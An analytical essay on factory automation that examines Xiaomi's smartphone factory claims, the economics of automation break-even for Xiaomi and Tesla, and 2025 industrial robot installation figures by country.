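Xiaomi reports an automation rate of 81%. If that is a share of the 200 or more steps in making a phone, people still do around 40 of them. Workers clean camera lenses under a microscope, inspect phones and step in when something goes wrong. VnExpress' *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* adds that they load components into machines and move finished phones to packaging. By July, the humanoid robots in Xiaomi's car factory succeeded 98% of the time in some tasks, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

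In *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, Zhakiyanova (2026) found about 220 workers overseeing a line in bright, white halls, with a phone produced every six seconds. This differs from the factory's popular image as an empty, dark building. *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) quotes an Indian industrialist's post from October that describes "no workers on the shop floor", no lights and a phone every second.

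The claims about output are harder to reconcile. One line making 600 phones an hour around the clock would produce about 5.3 million a year. New Atlas reports that the factory has 11 lines, which could make 58 million a year at that pace. Ten million a year is one phone every 3.15 seconds, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. So either most lines are slower than the one visitors see, or they stand idle much of the time. The factory could make one phone a second only at its peak, with six such lines running at once.

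Outsiders have confirmed that the line exists and that people work on it, but they haven't measured how well it performs. Schmidt visited at Xiaomi's invitation and couldn't take photographs. A group from Tsinghua University's *Immersion Day at Xiaomi* (2025) also toured the factory, but its account describes the production system without testing it. Xiaomi's figure of 99% good phones, compared with 98% for the industry, comes from a company representative quoted by Bernama.

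Xiaomi's newest claims are about iBrain, an AI system that helps tune the station that fits the back cover, where the gap on either side may be at most 0.05 millimetres. Engineers used to need about four hours to find the right settings, and iBrain now proposes them in two minutes, according to Jin (2026), in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*. Finding and fixing a fault on the line takes three minutes instead of two hours. These are the company's own numbers, but AI plausibly helps a lot here. Xiaomi developed the machines and their software itself, so its engineers know what each signal means. At 600 phones an hour, they can also test a new setting on 100 phones in ten minutes, while the distillation column at Yokkaichi might need four hours for a single result.

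### Shaping the product to suit the robot

A worker fitting a phone's back cover by hand picks it up, turns it the right way round, lines it up with the phone and feels whether it has clicked into place. A robot that took covers from a mixed box would need cameras and a trained model to do the same. But an engineer who controls the design can remove these difficulties. A tray holds every cover in the same position, a fixture clamps the phone in a known place, a slanted edge guides the cover in, and a sensor measures the pressing force, so the robot can repeat one stored movement. BMW's Figure 03 robot needs a large neural network largely because the parts it handles lie loose in containers.

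Tesla had partly designed the Model 3 for easy production. The car had one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the Model S, and its assembly line had fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than a conventional line. But Musk conceded that Tesla could have made the car much easier to produce. The battery pack, for example, had an opening for a front motor, which Tesla then sealed with a plate on every car with only a rear motor. Eliminating the opening would have saved a part, a production step and a possible leak. Musk told investors that early design decisions cost little to make but have a huge effect on what the factory costs later.

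Custom trays and fixtures fit one product, so the company has to make many units of it to pay for them. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that unattended production works mainly in high-volume, low-variety settings, such as a machining cell that makes one part for weeks. Workshops with short runs rarely recover the investment.

### Ten thousand units or ten million

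Suppose automating part of a line costs $5 million, including the design work, and saves six minutes of labour per unit. At $30 an hour that is $3, so the company breaks even after

$5,000,000 ÷ $3 ≈ 1.67 million units.

| Units made | Automation cost per unit | Labour saved per unit | Result per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 | $3 | $497 loss |
| 1.67 million | $3 | $3 | break-even |
| 10 million | $0.50 | $3 | $2.50 gain |

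The automation would have to save almost 17 hours of labour per unit to pay for itself if the company made 10,000 units, but at 10 million units the company gains $25 million from the same equipment.

This example leaves out upkeep, which can use up most of the saving. Bernstein's analysts estimated that automating half of final assembly might save Tesla five hours of labour per car, or $150, but that an engineer to look after the robots would cost $100 per car. The extra equipment cost about $4,000 for each car of yearly capacity, or over $550 per car if the model stayed in production for seven years. Automation would therefore lose Tesla about $500 per car, and more while the line ran below capacity. The analysts had no access to the plant, and Tesla's finance chief said its equipment cost per car was well below that of most competitors. But Musk agreed about upkeep, saying that the technicians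 who kept the mat robot running cost far more than placing the mats by hand.

The calculation looks better for Xiaomi. The table of its two lines implies a saving of 68 minutes of labor per phone, worth $6.80 at an assumed wage of $6 an hour. At that rate, the whole $330 million factory would pay for itself after about 49 million phones, or five years at full capacity. If the 220 workers and the 450 are each spread over two shifts, the saving halves and the payback time doubles to ten years. Both estimates overstate the payback time in one respect, because a conventional factory would also need a building and machines. Xiaomi can also convert a line to a new phone in ten hours instead of a week, so it can spread the cost over several models. Its new air-conditioner factory in Wuhan has similarly high volumes, producing a unit every 6.5 seconds with a peak capacity of seven million a year,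 according to Bernama's *Xiaomi Scales Smart Manufacturing at Wuhan Hub* (2026).

AI could lower the break-even point by making automation cheaper to adapt. If a robot that learned new tasks from examples cost $100,000 to buy and set up and saved the same $3 per unit, it would pay for itself after about 33,000 units. A workshop that made only 10,000 units of a product would have to use the robot on several products to recover the cost. AI is therefore most useful where volumes are too low to justify special trays and fixtures, but the cost of installing it and proving it safe is also hardest to recover there.

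### Five million robots

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year before, and installed more than 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The count includes robots with and without AI.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
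| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the total, but it has fewer robots relative to its workforce than some other countries. According to June 2026 figures from the International Federation of Robotics, China has 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea.

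New factories probably explain much of China's recent growth in robot installations. Its car industry installed 78,900 robots in 2025, 38% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These numbers don't separate new plants from refitted ones, but robots also seem to have come with new investment in Brazil, where China's domestic policies don't apply. Robot installations in Brazil's car industry more than tripled in 2025, and the IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the most likely reason.

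The president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) credits China's ten-year-old national robotics strategy, and the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes how the latest five-year plan puts robots at the centre of industrial policy. The plan shows that robots are a political priority, but the federation doesn't give subsidy amounts or estimate how many robots companies would have bought anyway. Its members include robot makers, which would benefit if other governments copied China.

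Chinese robot makers' share of their home market rose from about 28% to 57% over a decade, The Robot Report notes, before slipping to 55% in 2025. Local suppliers can make robots cheaper to buy and quicker to repair. But they can't have started China's robot boom, because they first outsold foreign makers there in 2024, when Chinese factories already had about two million robots.

Of the possible explanations for China's lead, lighter regulation has the least evidence. The United States doesn't require general approval before a machine goes on sale, yet it installed about a ninth as many robots as China. Germany requires a CE mark and has more than twice as many robots per worker as China. Rules on land and construction may matter more than machine safety rules. When Tesla announced its Shanghai factory in July 2018, it expected the first cars in about three years, but it delivered them in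 December 2019. Quick permits could explain that speed, but so could cheap construction, local government support or what Tesla had learned from the Model 3.
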